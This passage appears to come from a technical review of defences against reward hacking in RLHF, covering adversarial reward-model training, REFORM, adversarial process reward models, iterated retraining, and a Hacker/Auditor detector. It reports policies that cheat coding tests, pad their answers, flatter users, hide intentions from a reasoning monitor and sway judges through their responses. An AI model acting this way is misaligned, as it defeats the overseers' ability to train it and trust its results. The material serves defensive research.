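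HotFlip training gave substantial protection against random edits, and training on random edits gave some against HotFlip. Training on inserted sentences protected against both attacks more than PGD did. But in rerankers, the models that reorder search results, training on inserted sentences made edit attacks slightly easier, so a defence that helps one kind of model may weaken another. PGD was unreliable against inserted sentences, raising their success rate to about 4 per cent at a lower and a higher strength than the one in the table.

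No defence helped much against masked-model swaps, the attack whose output looks most like ordinary writing. Even the combined defence only raised the number of edits needed from 49 to 83. These are the most worrying results in the table for reward hacking, because a policy's responses are also fluent.

These figures also depend on how hard the attacker searches. Against a search-engine model hardened with character and word edits, a 128-step search succeeded 9 per cent of the time, while a wider, 512-step search succeeded 78 per cent of the time. A developer who ran only the smaller search would have thought the problem nearly solved. More ordinary data does not remove the weakness either. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million preference pairs, yet character and word edits defeated its 8-billion-parameter version in 84 per cent of attempts and its 3-billion-parameter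 version in 57 per cent.

### Policies trained on the hardened reward models

For policy training, Tamber and colleagues applied the combined defence at medium and high strength to 8-billion-parameter reward models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of these, and with an ordinary reward model for comparison. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the policies' responses to 1,024 prompts from WildBench and 750 from Arena-Hard, two sets of demanding user requests. It received each pair of responses in both orders and scored it from −2 to +2.

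With a drift penalty of 0.01, the policy trained with the high-strength reward model won 46.5 per cent of comparisons with the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and lost 42.5 per cent. With a penalty of 0.02, it won 45.8 per cent and lost 38.9 per cent. The medium-strength results were almost the same. All these differences were statistically significant but small, between 0.07 and 0.10 points on the judge's scale. The policies trained with hardened reward models drifted less from the starting model.

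The high-strength reward model produced a better policy than the ordinary one, although its loss on held-out preference pairs was slightly worse (0.158 against 0.157). The gap of 0.001 is too small to show that a less accurate reward model can train a better policy. But the result does suggest that the gain did not come from a closer fit to the preference data, since the fit had not improved at this strength.

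Tamber and colleagues interpret the lower drift and the judge's preference as signs of less reward hacking, but their comparison with the untrained starting model gives some reason for doubt. In that comparison, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model averaged +0.29 with the looser drift penalty and +0.21 with the tighter one. If that policy had already been exploiting the reward model at the expense of quality, the tighter penalty should have raised its score. The runs probably ended before quality began to decline, and the hardened reward models probably just gave a better training signal. Longer runs, preferably with some human judges, could test whether the hardened models also delay a decline.

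### Guiding a language model towards misjudged responses

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model's own scores to steer a language model as it writes new responses, rather than adding random typos, which poorly imitate what a policy writes. The method, REFORM, looks for good responses that score below the rejected response in their pair and bad responses that score above the preferred one.

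To find an underrated good response, REFORM uses a language model $\pi_D$ that has learned from the preference data to write preferred responses. At each position it takes the five most probable next tokens, $V_5$, asks the reward model to score the unfinished response with each of them, and picks

$$\arg\min_{t \in V_5}\big[R(x,y_{<i},t) - \alpha \log \pi_D(t \mid x, y_{<i})\big],$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would favour improbable tokens and is presumably a slip.) For an overrated bad response, a second language model, trained on the same pairs with the labels flipped, proposes the tokens, and the search picks the one with the highest sum of reward and weighted log-probability. In one case the prompt asks how to steal and share someone's personal data. The preferred response scored 3.4,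 and a misspelled bad response from the search scored 6.0.

A response therefore counts as preferred or non-preferred according to the model that wrote it. If a language model trained to write preferred responses chooses only among its five most likely tokens, it should still produce a preferred response, even when the reward model steers those choices towards a low score. This is reasonable to expect but not guaranteed. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged that most of the generated responses they checked kept their status, but Pathmanathan and Huang did not use these judgments to filter the training data. When they widened the choice to ten tokens, the search found more bad responses that the reward model overrated, but the text became less readable.

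The checks also cover only how harmful a response is. In one published example, the prompt asks for help with a cyberattack on a bank, and both original responses comply. The generated "preferred" response is a garbled refusal. Refusing is surely right here, but no annotator compared a refusal with either original response. The new label therefore depends on what the language model learned from the rest of the data, and would be wrong wherever the model learned the wrong preference.

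To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang select the 5 per cent of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these influence training most. They generate a good and a bad variant for each pair and keep the variants that reverse the ranking. They then pair each good variant with the original bad response, and each bad variant with the original good one. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the training set grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. This 10 per cent increase is what they would get if both variants of every selected pair had reversed the ranking. The search for bad variants did not always succeed, so the reported total may be an upper limit.

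The researchers then train a new reward model from scratch, because repairs that needed less compute failed. On PKU Beavertails, a set of safety comparisons, the original reward model ranked 68.8 per cent of test pairs correctly, and the fully retrained one 67.0 per cent. Continuing to train the original on the new pairs alone reduced its accuracy to 51.5 per cent, little better than guessing. A developer who wants to repeat the repair many times therefore has to retrain the model fully each time, or at least mix in the old data.

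### What REFORM's tests measure

For the robustness test, a language model rewrote the preferred responses in held-out pairs by padding them, capitalising or repeating harmful words, or misspelling them. Pathmanathan and Huang then measured how far the reward model's accuracy fell. On average, it fell less for the repaired reward model than for the original or for RRM, which used 340,296 training pairs on the Anthropic data. Capitalised words were a partial exception. In the version published at a 2026 conference, Pathmanathan and Huang put the average improvement in robustness at 35 to 45 per cent, across models that include Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B. The rewriting was separate from the search, but the repaired reward model had already encountered similar changes, because REFORM's own hard cases contain many misspellings and stray capitals.

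This test measures whether good responses keep their score when distorted. It reveals little about bad responses that score too highly, which reward hacking depends on. A reward model could pass by scoring distorted text higher than the original. One published example suggests this may happen. A response with repeated harmful words scored −8.4 under the original reward model and 8.8 under what appears to be the repaired one, which gave the undistorted response only 3.4.

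Pathmanathan and Huang consider the worry that a reward model so tolerant of distorted text might teach a policy to write such text. They reply that the starting model and the drift penalty will prevent this. That may be true of misspellings, but much of the protection then comes from the drift penalty, which is also used with ordinary reward models.

Policies trained on the repaired reward model were slightly less harmful by Gemini's rating and about as readable as before. This held for best-of-16 selection, reinforcement learning with early stopping, and direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on ranked pairs instead of scores. Diversity changed little, though it fell slightly on some measures. The harm rating runs from 1 for a complete refusal to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request, so a policy that refused everything would have received the best possible score.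 The results therefore give some evidence about harm but almost none about helpfulness.

The researchers stress that REFORM finds failures without explaining them, that no text search can cover every failure, and that they don't claim general robustness.

### Corrupting correct reasoning steps

Mathematical reasoning can be labelled more definitively. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can give a low score to a faulty argument even when the final answer is right. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one in a game against a generator, with both models starting from Llama-3.1-8B. The generator rewrites a correct step from a worked solution. The reward model then classifies the rewritten step as correct or incorrect, given the question and the solution so far.

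| Rewritten step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's payoff | Reward model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

If the generator makes the step wrong 90 per cent of the time, and the reward model accepts 30 per cent of the wrong steps, the generator's average reward is $0.9 \times 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.17$. There is no penalty for a wrong step that the reward model rejects, so the generator can try subtle errors. It gets no reward for finding good steps that the reward model wrongly rejects. The worked solutions, which supply half of the reward model's training examples, protect against that mistake. The other half are wrong steps from the current generator and its earlier versions, so that the reward model learns new errors without forgetting old ones. The two models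 take turns training, with five updates each.

The errors became subtler as training went on. In one problem, a die's faces change after the first roll, and the task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly calculated the probability in each of the two possible cases, 1/3 and 1/6, but then took their simple average, 1/4. The right answer is 2/9, because the two cases are not equally likely.

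Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, but they don't claim that training finds it. Their argument for convergence assumes that penalties for drift and low variety outweigh each player's influence on the other's incentives. The penalties seem to help in practice. Without the reward for variety, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 80.9 per cent. It fell to 79.2 per cent without the special optimiser, which damps the tendency of two competing models to keep adjusting to each other without settling.

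A program supplies the ground truth by comparing the rewritten step with the original, so nobody has to label individual steps. The rewritten step must stay close to the original in length and wording. The program then tests whether the two are algebraically equivalent and give the same numbers, and looks for faults such as division by zero, inconsistent units or a theorem applied where its conditions don't hold. But a step can differ from the original and still be correct, and the program may count it as an error.

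It is hard to tell from the published description how often that happens. Under the rule as printed, a step counts as wrong only if every check finds a fault, so a simple arithmetic error would not count. The late error about the die also shares little wording with the original step, although the program is supposed to discard rewrites that differ that much. Results on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each step, are somewhat reassuring. On part of its test set, the adversarially trained reward model agreed with the human labels more often than the alternatives did.

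### Results on unseen problems

Juneja and colleagues trained the reward model only on problems from the MATH dataset, then used it to guide four larger solver models, which sampled up to five candidates for each step. The strongest alternative was ReST-MCTS, which trains on steps from a tree search, labeled using final answers. Averaged over the four solvers, the adversarially trained reward model outperformed ReST-MCTS by 5.2 percentage points on OlympiadBench, 3.1 on JEEBench (an Indian engineering entrance examination), 2.6 on AIME25 and 1.6 on AMC. On held-out MATH problems, it did 0.9 points worse. This pattern would be expected if varied errors help mainly on unfamiliar problems.

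Those averages come from the individual scores in the paper, and their overall mean is 2.3 points, while the paper gives 3.4. One of the paper's printed averages cannot be right, because it puts the two reward models 12.6 points apart for the solver Gemma-3-27B, although they differ by at most 6.4 on any single benchmark. The claim that ReST-MCTS becomes harmful with larger solvers depends on that figure. On SciBench, a set of university science problems, the gains over ReST-MCTS were between 1.2 and 1.7 points. With the smallest solver, a prompting method that uses no trained reward model beat both reward models.

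Juneja and colleagues also used the finished reward model to train a policy, Gemma-3-12B, which scored 86.8 per cent on MATH500 and 58.6 on JEEBench. Training with ReST-MCTS as the reward gave 83.0 and 51.6, and rewarding only correct final answers gave 80.0 and 48.2. These results are better evidence than the chat experiments, because the benchmarks have known answers and the evaluation doesn't depend on another model's judgements. They cover only one policy, though, and correct answers don't show that the reasoning behind them improved.

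After adversarial training, the reward model still accepted some flawed proofs. One used the alternating series test on a series that doesn't alternate term by term, and another used Jensen's inequality outside the range where it holds. The checking program tests for this kind of fault, but the researchers suspect that their generator was too small to produce good examples of it. In a separate comparison, enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the reward model. Adversarial training took 72 GPU hours, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS.

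### What the designer has to know in advance

Every reward model in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles rewarded answers written as lists. A designer who suspects this bias can add an edit that turns prose into a list and penalise any rise in score, but typos and token swaps will give little help to a designer who doesn't suspect it. The edit-based defence needs a catalogue of changes that never improve a response. Such a catalogue is easy to write, but it protects best against the changes it includes, and turning prose into a list doesn't fit well because it sometimes does improve an answer. Shifting the embeddings requires almost no knowledge of the failure, but it gave little protection.

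REFORM needs no catalogue because the reward model's own preferences guide the search. If lists raise the score, the search will move towards them. But the designer has to supply preference data good enough to train one language model to write well and another to write badly. If the annotators overrated lists, the model trained on flipped labels would learn to avoid them, and the search would seldom find a bad response in list form. REFORM can therefore find errors the reward model made in learning from its data, but it is poorly suited to finding errors in the data itself. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest a further round of human labelling for the responses it finds, which would address this weakness but require work that the automatic labels were meant to avoid.

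The game between generator and process reward model doesn't require anyone to predict the particular mistake, but it does require a worked solution for every training problem and a program that recognises errors in it. Part of that program is again a catalogue of errors, such as unit errors and misapplied theorems. Few tasks outside mathematics have similar solutions and programs, and it is hard to say what the reference step would be for advice or conversation.

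With all three methods, the search for hard cases ended before policy training began, so the designer had to predict in some way what a policy would later exploit. Using responses from a policy during training avoids the need for this prediction, but someone still has to label them.

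## Updating the judge while the policy is trained

A reward model's mistakes do harm only when the policy reaches them, which can take thousands of steps. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports three tasks in which, under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward kept rising but true performance peaked and then fell. The fall began at around step 1,000 in a coding task where the policy learned to cheat its tests, step 3,500 in a task where it padded its answers, and step 4,000 in a chat task where it learned to give in to users who disagreed with it. A developer who collected the policy's responses at step 500 would probably have found few examples of these behaviors.

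Updating the judge during the run can catch such habits as they appear, but the policy then trains on a reward that keeps changing.

### Refreshing the reward model in rounds

The simplest way to keep up is to retrain the reward model in rounds on the current policy's responses. Anthropic did this in 2022 because its reward models were unreliable on high-scoring responses, for which they had little data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what a developer should carry over from one round to the next. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

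Their models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 or 160 million in the reward models. A gold judge with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold judge picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with a drift penalty of only 0.0001. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

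In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had drifted about 200 nats from its starting point, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance, even when the reward model trained only on the 1,000 newest comparisons and the policy restarted from the original model. The restarted run used the same amount of data and the same starting models as the first round, and differed only in which policy had written the responses. This is good evidence that fresh responses help, apart from any benefit of having more data.

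Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of this advantage must come from having more data, since the pooled reward model had four times as much by the last round. When Wolf and colleagues instead drew a fixed-size sample from all the rounds, the result was only slightly better than with the newest data alone. Old comparisons probably remain useful because a policy that restarts again produces the kinds of response it wrote early on, and the reward model has to score those correctly too.

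The researchers also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old data. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score, or averaged the parameters into a single model. At 70 million parameters, these methods did about as well as using the newest reward model alone. At 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest was, by the fourth round, nearly as good as pooling the data, but both methods require every old reward model to score every response during policy training.

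### Repairing the judge does not repair the policy

The starting policy mattered a great deal. Policies that restarted from the original model each round were the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though the reward model received new data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to lost variety. When a policy writes nearly the same response every time, reinforcement learning has few different responses to compare, so a better reward can't easily change the policy's behaviour.

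A compromise was to start each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final parameters. Average results improved from round to round, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Co-training in a single run carries a similar risk because the policy is never reset when the judge is updated. If a correction comes late, the judge may learn to recognise a bad behaviour after the policy can no longer unlearn it.

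Gains flattened after three rounds, and a small gap between the reward and the gold score remained after four. Gao and colleagues' 2022 formula also predicts shrinking gains. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$ to the final gold score, while going from three to four adds only $0.29\,\beta d$. But the formula divides one continuous run into rounds, so this experiment doesn't test it directly.

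Refreshing the reward model could help a large developer less. The first round used 1,000 comparisons, fewer than the roughly 2,000 at which Gao and colleagues saw more data begin to help, so this reward model had unusually large room to improve. The gold judge's labels were also correct by definition, which a developer's labels may not be.

### When repeated refreshing settles down

Would the process eventually reach a reward model that needs no further repair? Wolf and colleagues connect this to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they will later meet. Let $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ be the prompts and responses that result when a policy trains on a reward model with parameters $\phi$, and let $\ell$ be the reward model's loss. A reward model $\phi^*$ is stable if

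$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi^{*})}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big].$$

If a developer trains a policy on $\phi^*$, labels what the policy writes and refits the reward model, the result is $\phi^*$ again. A known theorem guarantees that repeating these steps converges steadily to such a point if the loss meets certain conditions and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses.

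Policy training often violates this last condition, and how badly depends largely on the strength of the drift penalty. Take two responses that are equally likely under the starting model and whose scores differ by 0.01. If training reaches its optimum, the higher-scoring response becomes $e^{0.01/\beta}$ times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is 1.1, so if retraining the judge reverses their order, what the policy writes hardly changes. These experiments used $\beta = 0.0001$, which makes the ratio $e^{100}$, so the same reversal switches the policy completely from one response to the other. This gives developers who want to update the judge frequently another reason to keep the drift penalty fairly high.

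A stable reward model can also be a bad one, because stability means only that the model fits the labels on its own policy's responses as well as it can, and those labels may be wrong.

### A Hacker and an Auditor

Refreshing the judge in rounds addresses errors only after the policy runs into them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, Mohammad Beigi and colleagues at UC Davis, Virginia Tech and Meta instead trained an attacker, the Hacker, to search for errors in a reward model that stays frozen, and a detector, the Auditor, to recognise what the Hacker finds.

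The Auditor is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters. It takes as input the reward model's internal activations just before the score is computed, a list of 4,096 numbers written $h_{x,y}$, rather than the response itself. Two responses can get the same score for different reasons, and the activations may show that difference even when the score doesn't. The output $A(h_{x,y})$, between 0 and 1, is the estimated probability that the response got its reward without exploiting the reward model.

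For honest examples, the researchers use the preferred responses in the human comparison data. The other examples come from the Hacker, which starts from the same model as the policy and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(h_{x,y})\big] - \beta_H D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $H$ is the Hacker and $\pi_0$ the starting model. With $\lambda_A = 0.5$, a response that the Auditor rates at 0.9 loses only 0.05 points. A rating of 0.2 costs 0.80, and a rating of 0.01 costs 2.30. The scores that the paper reports lie between 0 and 1, so an obvious exploit can lose more than it could ever earn.

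The Hacker's objective does not penalise good responses, so an excellent response with a high reward and a high rating from the Auditor would fully meet it. Adv-RM's attacker, by contrast, has to find a response that another reward model scores low. In a later comparison, Beigi and colleagues reported that 71 per cent of the Hacker's finds were real exploits. The share fell to 44 per cent when they trained the Hacker on the same reward as the policy, because that reward leads it to produce ordinary good answers. The version they use presumably still does this to some extent.

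The Auditor could also partly succeed by recognising the Hacker's style, because the Hacker writes the dishonest examples while the honest ones come from an existing dataset. Beigi and colleagues draw the prompts for both from the same source to prevent superficial shortcuts, but the responses can still differ in style. The problem should shrink over time, because the Hacker loses reward for any habit that lets the Auditor identify it.

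The training loss combines ordinary classification with a contrastive term, which pulls the Auditor's internal representations of honest responses together and separates them from those of exploits. Without this term, the Auditor's detection AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.76. The AUC is the probability that the Auditor rates a random honest response above a random exploit, and 0.5 is chance.

### Update schedules, replay and a slow target

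If the Auditor improves too quickly, all the Hacker's responses get ratings near zero, which gives the Hacker no signal about which changes would help. If it improves too slowly, the Hacker can keep using the same trick. The Auditor therefore updates once for every five Hacker updates during the first 200 steps. After that, it updates only while its average rating of the Hacker's recent responses exceeds 0.5, which means the Hacker is fooling it.

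A replay buffer stores up to 1,000 old exploits so that the Auditor can still detect them after the Hacker switches to new ones. A response enters the buffer only if it earned a high reward and the Auditor classified it as genuine. The Auditor trains first on the cases it still rates as most genuine, and when the buffer is full, it drops the cases the Auditor now detects easily.

The Hacker also trains against a slowly moving copy of the Auditor, called the target. After each Auditor update, the copy moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the Auditor's new parameters, so it takes about 138 updates to close half of a gap between them. This keeps the Hacker from adapting to every temporary fluctuation in the Auditor.

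These settings affected the policy trained afterwards. With the standard settings, 18.4 per cent of its programs cheated the tests. Omitting the 200 opening steps raised the figure to 25.5 per cent, shrinking the buffer to 250 cases raised it to 25.0, and making the target move twice as fast raised it to 21.5. Doubling the buffer to 2,000 cases barely helped. Tuning therefore improves the method, but even the worst of these settings did far better than ordinary training, which gave 56.9 per cent.

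### How the gate changes the reward

Once the game ends, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train the policy on a gated reward:

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\,A(h_{x,y})^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strict the gate is. In a test with honest and exploitative responses that all had high rewards, the reward model's average scores were 0.91 and 0.89, respectively, while the Auditor's average ratings were 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, an average honest response keeps a reward of $0.91 \times 0.89^2 = 0.72$, while an average exploit keeps $0.89 \times 0.21^2 = 0.04$. The coding task needed a stricter gate, $\gamma = 3$.

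This works only for positive rewards. If both responses scored −1, the gate would give the honest one −0.79 and the exploit −0.04, and the policy would learn to prefer the exploit. The paper does not explain how it scales the reward. Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores, a raw reward can easily be negative, and adding a constant to every score can change which response scores higher after gating. Anyone who reuses the gate has to shift the rewards so they are positive and check that the choice of zero point doesn't change the result.

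### A gate compared with retraining

The later version of the paper tests the method on Llama-3.1-8B. It measures sycophancy as the rate at which the policy abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming as the share of programs that GPT-4 judges to exploit the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 56.9% |
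| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's data | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Full method with gate | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's data accounts for nearly four fifths of the full method's reduction in sycophancy and almost two thirds of its reduction in code gaming. Using the Auditor as a gate accounts for the rest. The table also provides some independent support for Adv-RM in settings its developers did not try, although a rival group set up Adv-RM and may have tuned it less carefully than their own method.

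Training with the gate did not make the policies less useful. In the paper's first version, which used Llama-2-7B, 35.8 per cent of the gated policy's programs passed hidden tests, compared with 34.2 per cent after ordinary training. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because hidden tests don't depend on the Auditor or any other language model. But the gated policy still cheated in 19.6 per cent of its programs, compared with 4.2 per cent before reinforcement learning.

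None of these figures shows that continuing to challenge the judge during policy training helps. The Auditor learns only from the Hacker and the old comparison data, and it is frozen before policy training begins. Beigi and colleagues froze it because an Auditor that kept adapting would keep changing what the policy is optimised for. They also argue that an Auditor trained against deliberate evasion should withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. But the policy gets more reward when the Auditor rates its responses more highly, so its training also rewards evasion. In the table's comparison, a gate does better than retraining. Measuring the effect of continued challenge would require comparing this frozen Auditor with one that keeps learning from the policy's responses.

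### Transfer between kinds of cheating

An Auditor would be more useful if it could detect exploits it had not been trained on. In the experiments with Llama-2-7B, an Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padded answers with an AUC of 0.77, close to the 0.79 of one trained on padding. Its AUC for code gaming was only 0.58, little better than chance.

Yet when the researchers used this same Auditor as a gate in the coding task, code gaming fell from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent. Better detection can hardly explain so large a drop. A gate also shrinks rewards overall, which gives the drift penalty more relative weight. If the Auditor rates everything at 0.5, then $\gamma = 2$ divides every reward by four, which has the same effect as multiplying the drift penalty by four. Ordinary training with an explicit drift penalty reduced code gaming to a similar 48.5 per cent. The apparent transfer to code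 may therefore come mostly from a stronger pull towards the starting model.

Transfer between padding and sycophancy looks more genuine. An Auditor trained on padding reduced sycophancy to 42.1 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for the drift penalty. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced the average answer from 347 tokens to 178, compared with 268 for the drift penalty. A single Auditor trained on all three tasks did nearly as well on each as the specialised ones, so a developer who can name the likely exploits should train the Auditor on all of them.

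Training the Hacker only on code also changed its behaviour outside code. It gave in to users in 58.7 per cent of cases, up from 36.2 per cent, although nothing had rewarded this. A search for errors limited to one kind of task could therefore miss damage that training does on others.

### A judge that never stops learning

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, kept training the judge throughout policy training. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning, comes from the company Edison Scientific and needs only a set of reference answers. The judge is a language model that reads a question and one answer and outputs the probability that the answer is a reference rather than one the policy wrote. The policy's reward is that probability, or zero if the answer is malformed. After each batch, the judge is trained to distinguish the references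 from the policy's latest answers, without seeing the policy's reasoning.

This labelling can work even though it counts the policy's correct answers as negative examples. Suppose each question has one right answer, the references are always right, and the policy is right with probability $a$. If a perfectly calibrated judge sees equal numbers of reference and policy answers, it gives the right answer a probability of $1/(1+a)$ of being a reference and any wrong answer a probability of zero. A correct answer therefore gets a reward of 0.83 when the policy is right 20 per cent of the time, and 0.51 when it is right 95 per cent of the time. The reward for being right falls as the policy improves, but it always exceeds the reward for being wrong.

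The argument weakens when a question has several good answers. Correct solutions that the reference writer would rarely choose get low scores, and so do answers better than the references. In a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, the judge could still distinguish the policy's solutions from the references late in training, perhaps because correct expressions can take many forms.

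Bou and colleagues first tried tasks where a program could check the answers but wasn't used to train the judge. The table shows the share of correct answers, except for the puzzle, where it shows the program's reward, which includes partial credit for well-formed wrong answers.

| Task | Policy size | Reward from the checking program | Judge as large as the policy | Largest judge in the comparison |
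|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.6 billion | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% (4 billion) |
| Arithmetic puzzle in code | 1.7 billion | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% (32 billion) |
| Formula of a molecule | 8 billion | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% (32 billion) |

The large judges matched the checking program to within the margin of error in the first two tasks and beat it in the third, on molecules. A graded reward may help there because a program that marks every attempt wrong gives the policy nothing to learn from. But fine-tuning the policy on the references did better still on molecules, with 94.5 per cent correct. Training took longer with the large judges than with the checking program in the first two tasks, but on molecules the policy improved faster with the largest judge.

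Judge size was the main limit. On the puzzle, small judges stopped helping or made the policy worse as training continued, and a judge had to be about 19 times the policy's size to work better than the checking program as a source of reward. The researchers report the best score each policy reached during training, so the checking program helped to choose the result even where it did not supply the reward. A developer without such a program would not know when to stop training.

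### What continued learning prevented

The clearest sign that an updated judge can prevent reward hacking comes from a task with no right answer. Bou and colleagues trained a policy to write a plausible abstract for a research paper. The reference abstracts were real and all biomedical, but the policy's instructions did not mention this. For comparison, they trained another policy against a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5. They told this judge that the reference abstracts were biomedical and showed it one beside each generated abstract.

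With the frozen judge, the reward rose steadily, and by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When the judge kept learning, almost all the abstracts were biomedical, and they were about as varied as before training. A judge that keeps training soon learns that an abstract about oysters probably came from the policy, so it stops rewarding a repeated theme. A frozen judge that scores one abstract at a time cannot detect the repetition.

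Besides being frozen, Haiku was never trained on the references, and it gave a yes-or-no reward from a comparison, while the learning judge gave a probability for a single abstract. Freezing the learning judge halfway through would have been a cleaner test of freezing.

In the most demanding experiment, a policy with 32 billion parameters wrote, from the title alone, abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. The judge had 235 billion parameters. Biomedical experts who saw a real and a generated abstract together mistook the real one for the fake in 55 per cent of cases, up from 44 per cent before the policy's training. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Five language models made the same mistake in about 35 per cent of cases, up from at most 4 per cent.

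This measures resemblance to a real proposal rather than quality. Later abstracts based their hypotheses on preliminary findings, as successful proposals do, but the policy had only a title to work from, so the reward encouraged it to invent findings. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both models real results, which would at least let the judge check for invented ones.

Other methods use more reliable labels. Cooper (2025) optimises a policy and its reward model together, using rule-based checks to identify correct answers. Bou and colleagues list three more methods that update a reward model alongside the policy: PRIME, TANGO and AIRL-S. All three depend on knowing whether the final answer is correct.

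### Going in circles

Two models that keep responding to each other may never settle, even when each response is sensible. A toy example shows how. Let $x$ be how much longer the policy's answers are than they should be, with negative values for answers that are too short, and let $y$ be the bonus that the judge gives for length. The policy earns $xy$, so it lengthens its answers while $y$ is positive. The judge lowers $y$ while the answers are too long and raises it while they are too short. If both adjust at once with step size 0.1,

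$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.1\,x_t.$$

If the answers start at the right length and the bonus starts at 1, the answers grow and the judge reduces the bonus. The answers are at their longest when the bonus reaches zero, so the judge goes on to penalise length and the answers become too short. A full cycle takes about 63 steps. Squaring and adding the two equations shows that $x^2 + y^2$ grows by 1 per cent at every step, so after 100 steps the pair is 64 per cent further from balance than at the start.

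A drift penalty damps the swings by pulling $x$ towards zero. Replay helps because a judge that trains on the whole history responds to the average of past answers, which is much closer to the right length than the latest batch is.

The judge's accuracy in the grant experiment rose and fell repeatedly as the policy found something that fooled the judge, the judge learned to recognise it, and the policy found something else. This experiment used a replay buffer and a slowly moving judge. The judge's accuracy on the policy's old abstracts stayed high, so it was meeting new features each time and had not forgotten the old ones. The rate at which the abstracts fooled the outside language models also fluctuated, but it recovered after each drop. Bou and colleagues still count instability among the method's weaknesses, and a developer would have to choose carefully which checkpoint of the policy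 to keep.

Forgetting is simpler to fix than cycling, because developers can keep old data. This takes storage and training time, but the experiments with pooled comparisons and larger replay buffers both suggest that it is worthwhile, at least up to a point.

### Errors that the pair cannot see

The policy and the judge can also converge while both are wrong. This amounts to collusion, though it requires no intent. If a second judge labels the policy's responses and shares an error $c$ with the first, retraining on those labels can remove the first judge's own error $u$ but not $c$ (in Afrin and Shihab's notation).

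Suppose a worthless answer written as a list has a true quality of 0, with $c = 1$ and $u = 0.5$, and a plain answer has a true quality of 0.6 and no errors. The list scores 1.5 before the repair and 1.0 afterwards, so it still beats the plain answer's 0.6. The judge and the labeller now agree completely, and every measurement inside the loop has improved, but more rounds will push the policy further towards lists.

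Wang and colleagues cite two studies for their claim that policies and evaluators often come to share blind spots. In the first, by Wolf and colleagues, the reward models actually came closer to the gold judge with every round. In the second, policies trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intentions from it. Neither study measured shared blind spots, so for now the case for collusion depends more on the argument above than on experiments.

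The argument still shows that outside labels are necessary. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the gold judge supplied new outside information about the current policy in every round. The Auditor and the judge in Reinforced Adversarial Learning get their outside information from a fixed set of human preferences or reference answers. Such a set describes good responses to the questions it contains, but it can't be used to correct its own biases, and it is little help in judging whether a new kind of response is an improvement or a trick.

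A developer who cannot afford new labels at every step can still check for a shared error by having people who play no part in the training rate a random sample of the policy's current responses at regular intervals. With 400 responses, the share they approve has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, so a drop of 10 points between two samples would be hard to attribute to chance. The sample has to be random because, if the judge helps choose the responses, it will leave out the ones it wrongly rates as safe.

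## Language-model judges that apply written principles

A reward model's standard is stored in its parameters, so a developer has to collect new comparisons and retrain the model to change it. A constitutional judge reads its standard as text each time it grades a response, and a developer can edit that text in minutes. The drawback is that the judge receives the principles, the user's prompt and the response as one sequence of tokens, so the policy's writing reaches it in the same input as the grading instructions.

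A language-model judge can fail because it misreads the response, because text in the response sways it, or because the written principles don't cover the case. Gaps in the principles can be fixed by adding to them. Misreading and manipulation could still occur under a perfect constitution, because the fault lies in the judge.

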